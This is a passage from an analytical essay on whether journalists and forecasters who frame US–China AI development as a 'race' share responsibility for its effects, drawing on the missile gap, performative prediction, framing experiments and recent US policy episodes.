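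Much of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, archived by AGORA) doesn't depend on its claim that there is a race. The administration asks officials to consider a state's AI regulations when they award certain federal funds, and it asks for research into how AI systems work and how to control them. A reader who accepted that there was a race could support the research and oppose the funding rule. In *Noteworthy* (2025), the think tank CNAS's commentary on the plan, Vivek Chilukuri agreed that America should extend its advantage but objected to the word "dominance" because allies are already anxious about depending on American technology.

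### Tone

Tone is separate from recommendation, since opponents of racing can also write with great urgency. Arbel and Tokson, for example, call building superintelligence before anyone can make it safe "collective suicide with extra steps". Tone still affects how long readers think they have, whose side they think they are on, and what choices they think are available.

A reporter should mention a real deadline, such as a Senate vote on Thursday. China set 2030 as its target for leading the world in AI, and OpenAI turned that planning date into an American deadline when it warned the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", in a submission quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The word "us" also puts the reader on the American side, as "our lead" did in Lehane's letter. A reporter can write "the United States" instead and let readers decide whether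 to take its side.

Leaving out alternatives is the hardest of these habits to notice. Readers expect a writer to be informative enough, so if an article mentions only winning and losing, they will reasonably assume nothing else was worth mentioning. Austin said that what a statement leaves out can affect whether it is true. Arbel and Tokson overstate the effect of omission when they say that safety standards, slower development and treaties become inconceivable if the only question is who finishes first. The United States and China set up their channel for AI incidents while officials were still talking about competition, though a reader who had seen only the race coverage might have been surprised.

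### One paragraph written three ways

Here is an invented news paragraph about two invented companies.

**Plain version**

> "In July the Chinese company Beihe released a model that passes 80 per cent of a standard programming test. The American company Larkspur released one with the same score in March. China's government plans to spend $9 billion on data centres next year. The Senate votes on Thursday on a bill that would require safety tests before release, and officials from both countries will discuss shared tests in Geneva in October."

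**Race version**

> "China is now just four months behind the United States in the AI race. In July Beihe matched the 80 per cent score on a standard programming test that Larkspur set in March, and Beijing will pour $9 billion into data centres next year. On Thursday the Senate votes on whether American companies must stop for safety tests before release. The rivals will discuss shared tests in Geneva in October."

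**Advocate's version**

> "The Senate should reject Thursday's bill to require safety tests before release, because America should stay ahead of China in AI. In July, Beihe's model scored 80 per cent on a standard programming test, matching the score Larkspur's model reached in March, and China's government plans to spend $9 billion on data centres next year. Officials will discuss shared tests in Geneva in October, and until then Congress should leave American companies alone."

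All three versions contain the same dates, scores, sums and meetings. The advocate's version adds "should" three times, and a reader can find and reject each use. The race version never uses "should", but its author presents a gap between two companies on one test as a gap between two countries. "Just" makes four months sound short, "pour" makes the spending sound reckless or frightening, and "stop for" presents a test as a delay. Most readers could guess how the author would vote on Thursday. This makes the race version less candid than the advocate's, although it looks more like news.

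The plain version also involves choices. Its author put a Chinese release and an American bill in the same paragraph, so readers may still look for a connection, and she ended on the Geneva talks, which makes cooperation a little more prominent. But she leaves readers to decide what a four-month gap between two releases means and whether it has anything to do with the vote.

### Why the line is still useful

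Austin thought that a formula in a physics book is close to a pure statement and a simple order is close to a pure performative. Writing about AI has similar extremes. "Larkspur released a model in March" contains no recommendation, and "Congress should fund a crash programme to build AGI" is plainly advice. Both are easy to classify, even though the race version is not.

People also accept descriptions while rejecting the advice that usually comes with them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* accepts that AI poses real problems for national security and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. It concludes that a lead which can vanish so quickly isn't worth giving up safety rules for, whereas a hawk would take the same figures as a reason to speed up. Conversely, Arbel and Tokson deny that there is a race but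 still want American leadership in AI, by which they mean systems that are safer and more useful as well as more capable.

Readers can separate description from recommendation, but they won't necessarily do so, and a writer can make it easier or harder for them. The advocate's version makes it easier because a senator who disagrees with it knows which sentence to argue with, whereas a senator who disagrees with the race version would first have to ask what "behind" means.

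## How far accuracy excuses the writer

The race version of that invented paragraph got every date and figure right, so its writer could still use the messenger view as a defense. But a harmful claim about a race can go wrong in several ways. It can be plainly false, true but missing something important, or false when the writer makes it and true later. It can also be an accurate quotation of a claim that nobody has supported with evidence.

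### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to fear that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles than the United States, and this "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), a set of papers the agency kept secret for decades, shows how inaccurate the official estimates were.

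| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
| --- | --- |
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | Probably 140 to 200 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |

Even the last figure was too high. The space historian Dwayne Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, puts the real number at four. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in January 1961, recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that he discovered within three or four weeks that the gap was in America's favour.

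The analysts had a fairly good excuse. They knew from watching Soviet test flights that the missile worked, but they couldn't see enough of the country to count the missiles. In a draft briefing note from February 1961, the CIA's Sherman Kent admitted that the analysts would rather have given no numbers but felt that the threat left them no choice. They also reasoned that there could be deployed missiles even without firm evidence of them. That is sensible when a rival hides things, but someone who reasons this way can find nothing for years and still believe in the missiles. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". British analysts did better with much the same raw intelligence, though, so the evidence alone doesn't explain the Americans' mistake.

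John F. Kennedy, who campaigned on the missile gap, had a weaker excuse. Until January 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, officials estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, not how many it probably would. An analyst who said it could have 500 might have been right about what its factories could produce. Kennedy turned that possibility into a prediction when he said on television in October 1960 that the Soviets "are going to be ahead of us". Eisenhower's officials had given him lower figures, but he preferred those of the Air Force, which stood to gain from a large Soviet threat. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

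In 1958 a reporter could have written that the Soviet Union might have 500 missiles within three years, and cited the source. She would have raised a false alarm without doing anything wrong, because she had good grounds and kept the word "might". Kennedy could have done the same. This suggests that the messenger view should protect careful writers even when they turn out to be mistaken.

### A commissioner's remark

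In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI as the top recommendation of its annual report. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Reuters printed the remark without questioning it, in a story of about 300 words.

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, looked for the evidence the same day. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he wrote that the commission's report had 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentioned AGI only a few times, always in the sections that recommended racing to build it. He found nothing in the report to support what Helberg had said, and Helberg didn't reply to his request for comment. Lovely added that China might still be rushing to build AGI.

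He also found signs that the commissioners didn't know the subject well. They referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and described OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". They also gave two very different targets for a crash programme, first defining AGI as AI that is as good as people or better in every cognitive domain, and then adding that it would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task".

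One reader replied online that Lovely's criticism was important but badly flawed. Lovely had complained about missing references while giving few of his own, and had relied on a Chinese plan from 2017, which is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted seven years later. If China had secretly decided to race, it had probably done so recently. The reader also thought the technical slips hardly mattered, since people can confuse product names and still be right that AGI would be enormously important.

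Lovely answered that he had also cited more recent material, and that if a commission like this one couldn't find evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, its failure was fairly convincing evidence that there wasn't one. This argument is the reverse of the CIA analysts' reasoning about missiles, and its strength depends on how hard the commission had looked. A commission that has already decided what to recommend may not look very hard. But Lovely only needed to show that Helberg had given readers no reason to believe China was racing, which is a weaker claim than that it wasn't, and the reader's objections don't weaken that point.

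Reuters quoted Helberg correctly, and by attributing the remark it vouched only that he had made it. But readers will assume that he had evidence, because they know he helped to oversee a long official report on China. Palantir sells AI to the US military, and Transformer reports that Helberg, now an under secretary of state, has advised its chief executive. Readers were unlikely to know about that connection.

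A reporter on a deadline can't read 793 pages, but she can search them for "AGI" in a few minutes, or ask Helberg how he knows. If he has no good answer, one more sentence would fix the story: "The commission's report gives no evidence that China is trying to build AGI." Similarly, under American and English defamation law, a newspaper that repeats a libel is generally as liable as the person who first made it, except in fair reports of official proceedings. The exception makes sense because the public needs to know what official bodies recommend. For the same reason, Reuters was right to report the recommendation, however poor the case for it was. But that reason doesn't cover Helberg's remark, which went beyond anything in the report.

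### China's aims, as far as anyone can tell

In his book chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh called the race story a largely American construction. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, he writes that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and "in significant regards" remains one, because a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. He doesn't dismiss AGI, and he thinks it plausible that AI will at some point allow whoever is ahead to stay ahead indefinitely. He objects to Westerners attributing to China an aim that it hasn't shown.

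He and Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI policy, made a similar case in The Wire China in 2025. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had never made AGI a national priority. The government wanted companies to adopt AI so that the economy would depend less on low-cost exports. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer, and officials haven't tried to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. Rendall and colleagues add that they don't yet see the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons development.

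Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who commented on Lovely's article, also relayed what the physicist Steve Hsu had heard from officials, investors and researchers while visiting China in 2024. Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race, and a quiet confidence that China could catch up later if anything important happened. This account is second-hand, but Hsu had predicted for years that China would overtake the West, so he wasn't just reporting what he wanted to believe.

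The evidence on the other side mostly concerns companies and researchers. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, although Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes general AI as "a key strategic goal" of research in both countries. There are also a few signs of state interest. The Bank of China announced a trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment in AI and robotics, the authorities warned leading AI specialists not to travel to the United States, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

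ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* (2025) presents the dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer's best point is that DeepSeek's success led to more high-level meetings and more money, but ChinaTalk thought the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* examines Chinese hopes of reaching AGI through self-improving AI and judges that China is "not close".

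According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), good Chinese models are weak evidence of what the government wants, and Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress before. Some called DeepSeek's January 2025 release a "Sputnik moment", though later analysis suggested that simply extrapolating existing trends would have predicted the model's performance.

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian says that before asking whether China takes AGI seriously, people should say what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. She describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai where people mock AGI hype by saying the bar is "all about bubbles". In late 2026 a careful reporter could write: "Several Chinese companies want to build AGI, but there is no good public evidence that China's government is trying to build it before the United States." "China is racing to AGI" goes well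 beyond the evidence. So does "There is no race", because nobody outside the Chinese government can rule out a secret project, and the companies may be competing with American ones whatever their government wants.

### True but selective

China's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and American writers often quote it. Fewer mention that the plan also set a target for the size of the industry, one trillion yuan by 2030. Lovely put that target at about $190 billion in 2024 dollars, while a market forecast at the time already had China reaching $155 billion. The target is ambitious, but it looks more like industrial policy than a plan to dominate the world with superintelligence. A reader who knows only about the goal of leading the world could easily think otherwise.

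Sceptics can be selective too. A writer who pointed out today that AGI is missing from the AI+ Initiative but omitted the line in the Five-Year Plan would be accurate but misleading. Transformer's article mentions both and argues that the wording in the Five-Year Plan is too cautious to commit the government to much.

Every writer has to leave out most facts, so omission isn't a fault in itself. It becomes one when a writer leaves out a fact that she knows and has room for, and that would probably change the reader's conclusion. A writer who has never heard of the trillion-yuan target has been lazy at worst. But one who cut it because it weakened her story has misled her readers, and the accuracy of each sentence does little to excuse her.

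### False now, true later

Suppose a columnist wrote in 2024 that the Chinese government was racing to build AGI when it wasn't, and it started in 2027. His claim was still false, because it was about 2024, though he will probably say that events proved him right. Similarly, a man who tells the neighbours that the couple next door are getting divorced, when they aren't, is spreading a false rumour even if they separate three years later.

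China may have started racing for its own reasons, in which case the columnist was wrong in 2024 but his mistake made no difference. Or it may have been responding to a crash programme that officials in Washington began because they believed columns like his. In that case, the race that seems to vindicate him is part of the harm he did, an example of what Merton called a "reign of error".

The columnist could have written something true instead. The reader who criticised Lovely thought China probably hadn't been racing by then but might start in response to an American push. The claim "China may begin to race if the United States does" was reasonable in 2024 and would still look reasonable in 2027. It would also have given American officials a reason to hesitate.

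### Forecasts that change the outcome

The columnist had made a claim about the present, so later events couldn't make it true. A forecast is about later events, and when the forecast changes those events, it is harder to say what it means for it to be accurate.

Herbert Simon studied this problem in a 1954 paper on election polls. If a pollster announces that a candidate will get 52 per cent of the vote, some people may join the winning side and others may rally to the underdog, so publishing the forecast can make it wrong. Simon showed that the pollster can still publish a correct forecast if she knows what the vote would be after each forecast she could publish, and if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the vote. Under those conditions, a graph of the actual vote against the published forecast must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

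Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani published much the same result that year, for forecasts such as crop prices, which farmers consult before deciding what to plant. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues extended the idea to machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower will probably default and so charges more interest, which makes default more likely. They called a prediction rule "performatively stable" if it is the best rule for the world its use creates.

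But a curve can cross the diagonal more than once. Suppose governments respond to a forecaster's published estimate of the chance of a race. If she publishes a figure below 40 per cent, they relax and the real chance is 10 per cent. If she publishes one above 60 per cent, they become alarmed and the real chance is 90 per cent. Between 40 and 60 per cent, the real chance rises by four points for every point in her forecast. A tipping point like the one in the assurance game could produce this steep section.

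| Published forecast | Real chance of a race |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 10% |
| 45% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 70% |
| 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% |

A writer who published a forecast of 10, 50 or 90 per cent would be exactly right, but the 50 per cent forecast is unstable. If she publishes 55 per cent, the actual chance becomes 70, and if she then corrects her forecast to 70, the chance becomes 90. If she had started at 45 per cent, the same honest corrections would have taken her forecast down to 10.

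Rewarding confident forecasts doesn't settle which forecast a writer should publish. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. If she publishes 10 per cent and the real chance is 10 per cent, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. A forecast of 90 per cent that matches the real chance also gets 0.09, while a matching forecast of 50 per cent gets 0.25. The score therefore favours both 10 and 90 per cent over 50, but gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

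If she publishes 90 per cent, then, she can't defend her choice by saying that the forecast was accurate, because a forecast of 10 per cent would have been just as accurate and would have left the world much safer. She needs some other reason, and if she knows how governments will respond, it is hard to see what a good one would be. She could have published 10 per cent honestly, because it would have been true when people read it.

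This argument depends on the steep part of the curve. Suppose the real chance rises only from 30 to 50 per cent as the forecast goes from 0 to 100. Then the only accurate forecast is 37.5 per cent, and publishing 10 per cent to calm people down would be a lie. Whenever the chance rises by less than a point for each point in the forecast, only one forecast is accurate. Few forecasters have ever influenced two governments more than that, and *AI 2027* probably didn't either, although the vice president read it.

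Sometimes no forecast a writer publishes can be accurate. Suppose governments ignore any forecast that puts the chance of a race at 50 per cent or less, and the actual chance is then 90 per cent. A higher forecast scares them into a treaty, which cuts the chance to 10 per cent. Whatever she publishes will be wrong. (Simon's result doesn't apply, because the governments' response jumps at 50 per cent.) A warning of 90 per cent would be badly wrong but very useful, because it would lead to the treaty.

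### Prognoses that end treatment

Doctors in intensive care face a version of this problem, with much higher stakes for each forecast. After a severe brain haemorrhage, a doctor may predict that the patient won't recover. The family agrees to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The death seems to confirm the prognosis, but nobody knows whether the patient would have recovered if treatment had continued.

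In a 2001 study of such patients in *Neurology*, Kyra Becker and colleagues found that the level of medical support was the most important predictor of how a patient did, and that some patients in poor-prognosis groups did reasonably well when doctors treated them aggressively. Deaths that follow the withdrawal of support also enter the statistics doctors use for later prognoses, so a pessimistic rule can help produce the evidence that seems to confirm it. American guidelines now advise doctors, in most such cases, not to write new do-not-resuscitate orders before the second full day in hospital.

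Forecasters of an AI race may have a similar problem with their evidence. Someone who points out that past rivalries usually turned into arms races should ask how many did so because advisers had told leaders that a race was inevitable. Medical researchers can at least compare patients whose doctors withdrew treatment with those whose doctors continued it, but there is only one US–China rivalry, so nobody can compare it with the same rivalry without the forecasts.

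A doctor has far more influence over a patient than a journalist has over a government, since the doctor's prognosis may decide the treatment. Still, the medical remedy is useful. Under the guidelines, doctors should wait for better evidence and keep treating the patient in the meantime, but they don't have to be cheerful or hide bad news.

### The messenger's reply

A defender of the messenger view can easily concede that Helberg's remark needed a check, that the 2030 goal needed its context, and that the columnist shouldn't have called a possibility a fact, because accurate reporters already accept standards like these. But the defender should resist the lesson of the forecasting example, because it seems to invite writers to choose what they say based on its effects.

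Nobody knows how the reactions of Washington and Beijing depend on a published forecast. A forecaster who adjusts her number to influence them may get even the direction of the effect wrong, and then she has given up her honest judgement for nothing. Permission to adjust forecasts for their effect would also apply to everyone. Aschenbrenner thinks it would be a disaster if America didn't take the race seriously, so he could choose 90 per cent as conscientiously as a pacifist could choose 10.

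If readers learned that the writer picked her forecasts for their effects, they would also stop believing them. Anything she published would then hardly change the real chance, so only one forecast would be accurate, and readers would not believe it when she gave it.

These are good reasons for an ordinary reporter to say what she believes and leave the consequences to others. They are weaker for someone who has seen officials act on her forecasts, because she has some evidence of how officials respond. Even then, she can be both honest and cautious by publishing more than one number. In the example, she could say that the chance of a race is about 10 per cent if both governments expect restraint and about 90 per cent if they expect a race. Both figures are true, and publishing them together shows officials that they partly determine the outcome. A newspaper might print only the second figure,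 but it would then be responsible for the omission.

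## What is known about the effects of race language on readers and governments

Forecasters who want to account for their influence on governments, and anyone who wants to blame them for it, need to know roughly how large that influence is. The co-author view requires that race language changes what people believe, that those beliefs change what a government does, and that a rival government responds. For the view to cover ordinary reporters as well as lobbyists, a neutral description must be able to start this chain without anyone urging a race. Researchers have used formal models to suggest how that could happen, but few have checked whether it does.

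### Experiments on readers

The best-known experiment on the word "race" is about climate change. In a 2017 study by the psychologists Stephen Flusberg, Teenie Matlock and Paul Thibodeau, 3,000 Americans on an online platform read a short fictional news article, according to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*. Some read about a "war against" climate change, others read about a "race against" it, and a third group read a version that just called it an issue. The psychologists also varied whether the country's emissions targets were in the near or distant future.

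People who read the war version saw more urgency and risk than people who read the race version, and said they were more willing to change their own behaviour. The dates of the targets did not affect this difference. Readers of the plain version tended to fall in between, so "race" may have alarmed people slightly less than plain English did.

This result counts against the view that the word "race" is inflammatory in itself, although "arms race" may work more like "war". The experiment isolated the effect of wording quite well, because every version described the same American effort to cut emissions. But the race it described was against a problem, so it didn't test how a rival such as the Chinese government might respond to American newspapers. The psychologists also measured only what people said they would do, straight after reading.

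Language can also make readers more anxious without making them more willing to act. In *The climate battle in America*, Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025) tested war metaphors on Democrats and Republicans, measuring their attitudes before and after they read. According to Lancaster University's summary, the metaphors made both groups more anxious, especially the Republicans, but the Democrats were more likely to change their attitudes and become willing to act. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between "war" and "race", and smaller tests of the war metaphor don't always find significant effects.

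The closest thing to a test of AI race language is an older study by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and registered their analysis in advance. Everyone in the relevant part of the survey read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. Three of the four groups then read a short news article.

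| Group | What the article added | Effect on support for more military AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | No article | (Baseline) |
| Pro-nationalist | America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official | None found |
| Risks of an arms race | The race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from Elon Musk | Lower support |
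| Common humanity | The same danger, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for everyone's good | None found |

None of the articles measurably changed support for working with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the online version of these results, gives the fall in support for military AI after the Musk article as 27 per cent, while the summary of the full report calls it slight. The 27 per cent figure doesn't mean that 27 per cent of readers changed their minds. Zhang and Dafoe were also comparing three articles on two questions. If they had tested six unrelated effects, none of them real, they would still have had about a one in four chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent standard. The result is mildly encouraging for people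 who write warnings, but somebody should repeat the study.

Advocates of racing may be more surprised that the pro-nationalist article had no detectable effect. The study may have had too few readers to detect a modest one. With about 500 people in each group, a survey will usually detect a difference of nine percentage points on a yes-or-no question but will miss a difference of five points about two-thirds of the time.

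The description everyone read first may have already persuaded them that America must compete, leaving the official's advice little to add. This explanation matters for the moral argument because it would mean the description caused the harm. But it is also possible that neither the description nor the advice affected anyone. Zhang and Dafoe can't distinguish these explanations because every participant read about a race. Their experiment measures what advocacy adds to a description, but the co-author view depends on the effect of the description alone.

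Many respondents also saw no conflict between competing and cooperating, so accepting that there is a race doesn't necessarily mean giving up on talks. On average, respondents weakly agreed both that America should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, and only −0.12 among people who had read about the risks.

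No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary whether readers see US–China AI development described as a race. Researchers could run one fairly easily by giving each person one version of the same paragraph, like the plain, race and advocate's versions of the story about Beihe and Larkspur, and then asking whether Congress should require safety tests. If the race version lowered support as much as the advocate's version did, reporters would have good reason to worry about their word choice. The researchers would need roughly 1,600 readers for each version to detect a five-point difference reliably.

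### What the polls can show

Polls give some idea of what Americans believe after nine years of race talk, though they can't show where people got their opinions. In June 2026, 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats said it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI (Pew Research Center, 2026). Seth and Quaggin reported from the same survey, in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, that more than a third of Americans thought China was already ahead.

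RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race for dominance. People who said they were more familiar with AI applications attached more importance to American leadership. They may have formed this view from coverage of the race, or people who like AI may be more likely both to use it and to want their country to lead in it.

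In April 2026, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if this might mean ceding the lead to China. Race language may have convinced many people that there is a race without convincing them that winning it matters more than safety. A politician who cites public opinion as a reason to drop safety rules therefore has a weak argument, though officials sometimes act without public support.

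### Tracing the story through Washington

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim took a historical approach in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026). In an article for Transformer that draws largely on that paper, Liu compares what technology companies said about China with what they wanted from the government, and traces how money and staff moved between companies, think tanks and the White House.

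The article is most convincing about how companies used the race story. OpenAI's comments on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. When California considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety tests on powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

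It is harder to show that the story worked. Governor Gavin Newsom did veto SB 1047 in 2024, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, overstated the case when she told Transformer that anyone in Washington can get something done by attaching the word "China" to it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the ban's supporters had argued that state rules would help China.

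Officials have sometimes used the race argument to defend a decision already made. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office, the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, then said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke the order. But the Republican platform had promised six months earlier to repeal it, so news of R1 can't have been the reason.

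The evidence of influence is stronger for the Biden administration's chip controls. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who found, in January 2025, that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior officials came back to China. A WIRED investigation traced the main work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and in the White House science office. This is fairly good evidence that officials acted on a belief about a race, but weaker evidence that writers gave them that belief, since the officials also had intelligence briefings and some had been writing about China themselves. Many people were saying similar things, and other officials had to approve each decision, so it is difficult to credit the controls to any one author.

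Believing in a race also doesn't determine which policies someone supports. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls so that America would win, while Nvidia said America would win by "sharing our technologies with the world". Politicians in both parties use race language but tend to differ on regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, saying "we want to win against China", much as the Republican Ted Cruz does. Liu and Widder (2026) report in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* that the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and a "wake-up call" after DeepSeek's release. Democrats, however, tend to argue that well-designed rules would help.

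Talk of a race may make some options embarrassing to propose. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. A senator with less secure support might have cancelled the event.

Nearly everyone in this history was asking for something. The companies wanted contracts, lighter regulation or limits on their competitors, and the think-tank authors wanted particular policies. If their words influenced Washington, that is a reason to hold responsible advocates and those who described the race while having a stake in it. A reporter who only covered the hearings can fairly say that nobody has traced a policy to her work.

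### The order that Trump postponed

A single decision should be easier to explain than nine years of policy. On May 21, 2026, Trump called off the signing of his order on voluntary AI reviews a few hours before the ceremony. The order would have given the government access to advanced models for up to 90 days before wider release. Binkley (2026), in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, reported that Trump was worried about America's lead. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quoted him as saying that the order "could have been a blocker".

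Other explanations emerged within hours. Nextgov spoke to four people with knowledge of the decision and still found the reason unclear, though some of them said that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). If so, China was a presentable reason for something he wanted to do anyway, which fits Biggs's suspicion that some beliefs only rationalise what people already want.

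However, David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, does seem to have made the race argument to Trump in private. The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026) relays reports by Politico and others that he telephoned Trump that morning and warned that the order would hurt America in its race with China. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) names Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as leaders of the same last-minute push, although Musk denied killing the order. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the vetting system, which suggests that two of the companies supposedly in the race didn't think the system would make them lose.

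If the race argument did stop the order, it did so only briefly, because Trump signed a new one on June 2. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, compared the two texts and found them nearly identical, except that the new order cut the review period from 90 days to 30. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*, suggested that a longer period might have seemed too burdensome for a fast-moving industry, which is as much a commercial reason as a strategic one. The race argument may therefore have delayed the order by twelve days and shortened the government's review of each model by two thirds. That would be a real loss for anyone testing a dangerous system, but much less serious than abandoning oversight.

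Even with this much reporting, the account of the decision remains uncertain. Lennett attributes to Sacks the remark that the order was "just something doomers wanted", but Axios had attributed it to an unnamed source. The episode also can't separate description from advocacy as the moral argument requires, because Sacks was reportedly telling Trump how the order would affect America's chances in a race, hours before he was due to sign it, rather than reporting that a race existed.

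### A remark in Shanghai

The best-known evidence about how race language affects China is a remark that Samm Sacks described to Transformer. She was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025, just when the White House published its AI Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

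The mechanism is plausible because a Chinese official who proposes slowing down has to answer colleagues who say that the Americans won't. Those colleagues could quote a sentence from the plan as support.

But this is one person's remark, which Transformer's readers get second-hand. The participant may have been right about the meetings he or she attended but wrong about the resulting policy. People who lose an argument also have an understandable motive to blame foreigners for it. The plan also didn't stop the Chinese government from talking about cooperation. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation to coordinate work on AI.

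Sacks's account also concerns a government announcing its own policy, which Chinese officials had good reason to take seriously. They could read the announcement on the White House website, so an American reporter who quoted it added very little to the problem. The same words in a newspaper's own voice would have told them less about American policy. The account is therefore some evidence that governments should be careful how they describe themselves, but hardly any evidence that press coverage does harm.

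### Races in a meeting room

People can act out a crisis many times in a role-playing game, but they can't rerun the summer of 2025 with a different opening line. In *Intelligence Rising*, a game that began in 2018, teams play governments and technology companies trying to build radically transformative AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours of play. An independent specialist questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

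The facilitators recalled that companies in the games told governments how much they cared about safety and then often neglected it. American and Chinese companies usually sided with their own governments, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Players stole each other's models in game after game. They found it hard to cooperate unless a government stepped in, and deception was common even after they had agreed to slow down. Yet good outcomes almost always required cooperation. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so there was not always a single winner.

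Over four years, the facilitators became much more worried about a race leading to war. They also became more willing to accept China "winning" a race, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. This suggests that repeated exposure to a race doesn't necessarily make people more determined to win it.

However, the games didn't test the effects of language, because they didn't compare otherwise similar players who heard the situation described differently. The rules put the players in conditions resembling a race, and one of the game's purposes is to make people aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were also summarising facilitators' impressions, which are useful for spotting what can go wrong but don't show how often it would. The games may therefore provide some evidence of how people behave once they are racing, but not of whether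 a description or a piece of advocacy made them start.

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had a few dozen Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma. They told some students it was the "Wall Street Game" and others it was the "Community Game". About a third of the Wall Street players cooperated in the first round, compared with about two thirds of the Community players, although the payoffs were the same.

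In 2012 the economist Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found that a similar change to the game's name made no difference when the players took turns and the second knew what the first had done. This suggests the name mattered because it changed what players expected of each other. If so, it worked much as a report about a rival does in the assurance game.

Nobody told the students in these experiments to compete, so the results are the best evidence that a description alone can make people less cooperative. But the students knew almost nothing else about their partners, whereas governments have embassies, spies and decades of experience with each other, and can often see what a rival has done before they respond.

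### When policy doesn't follow the rhetoric

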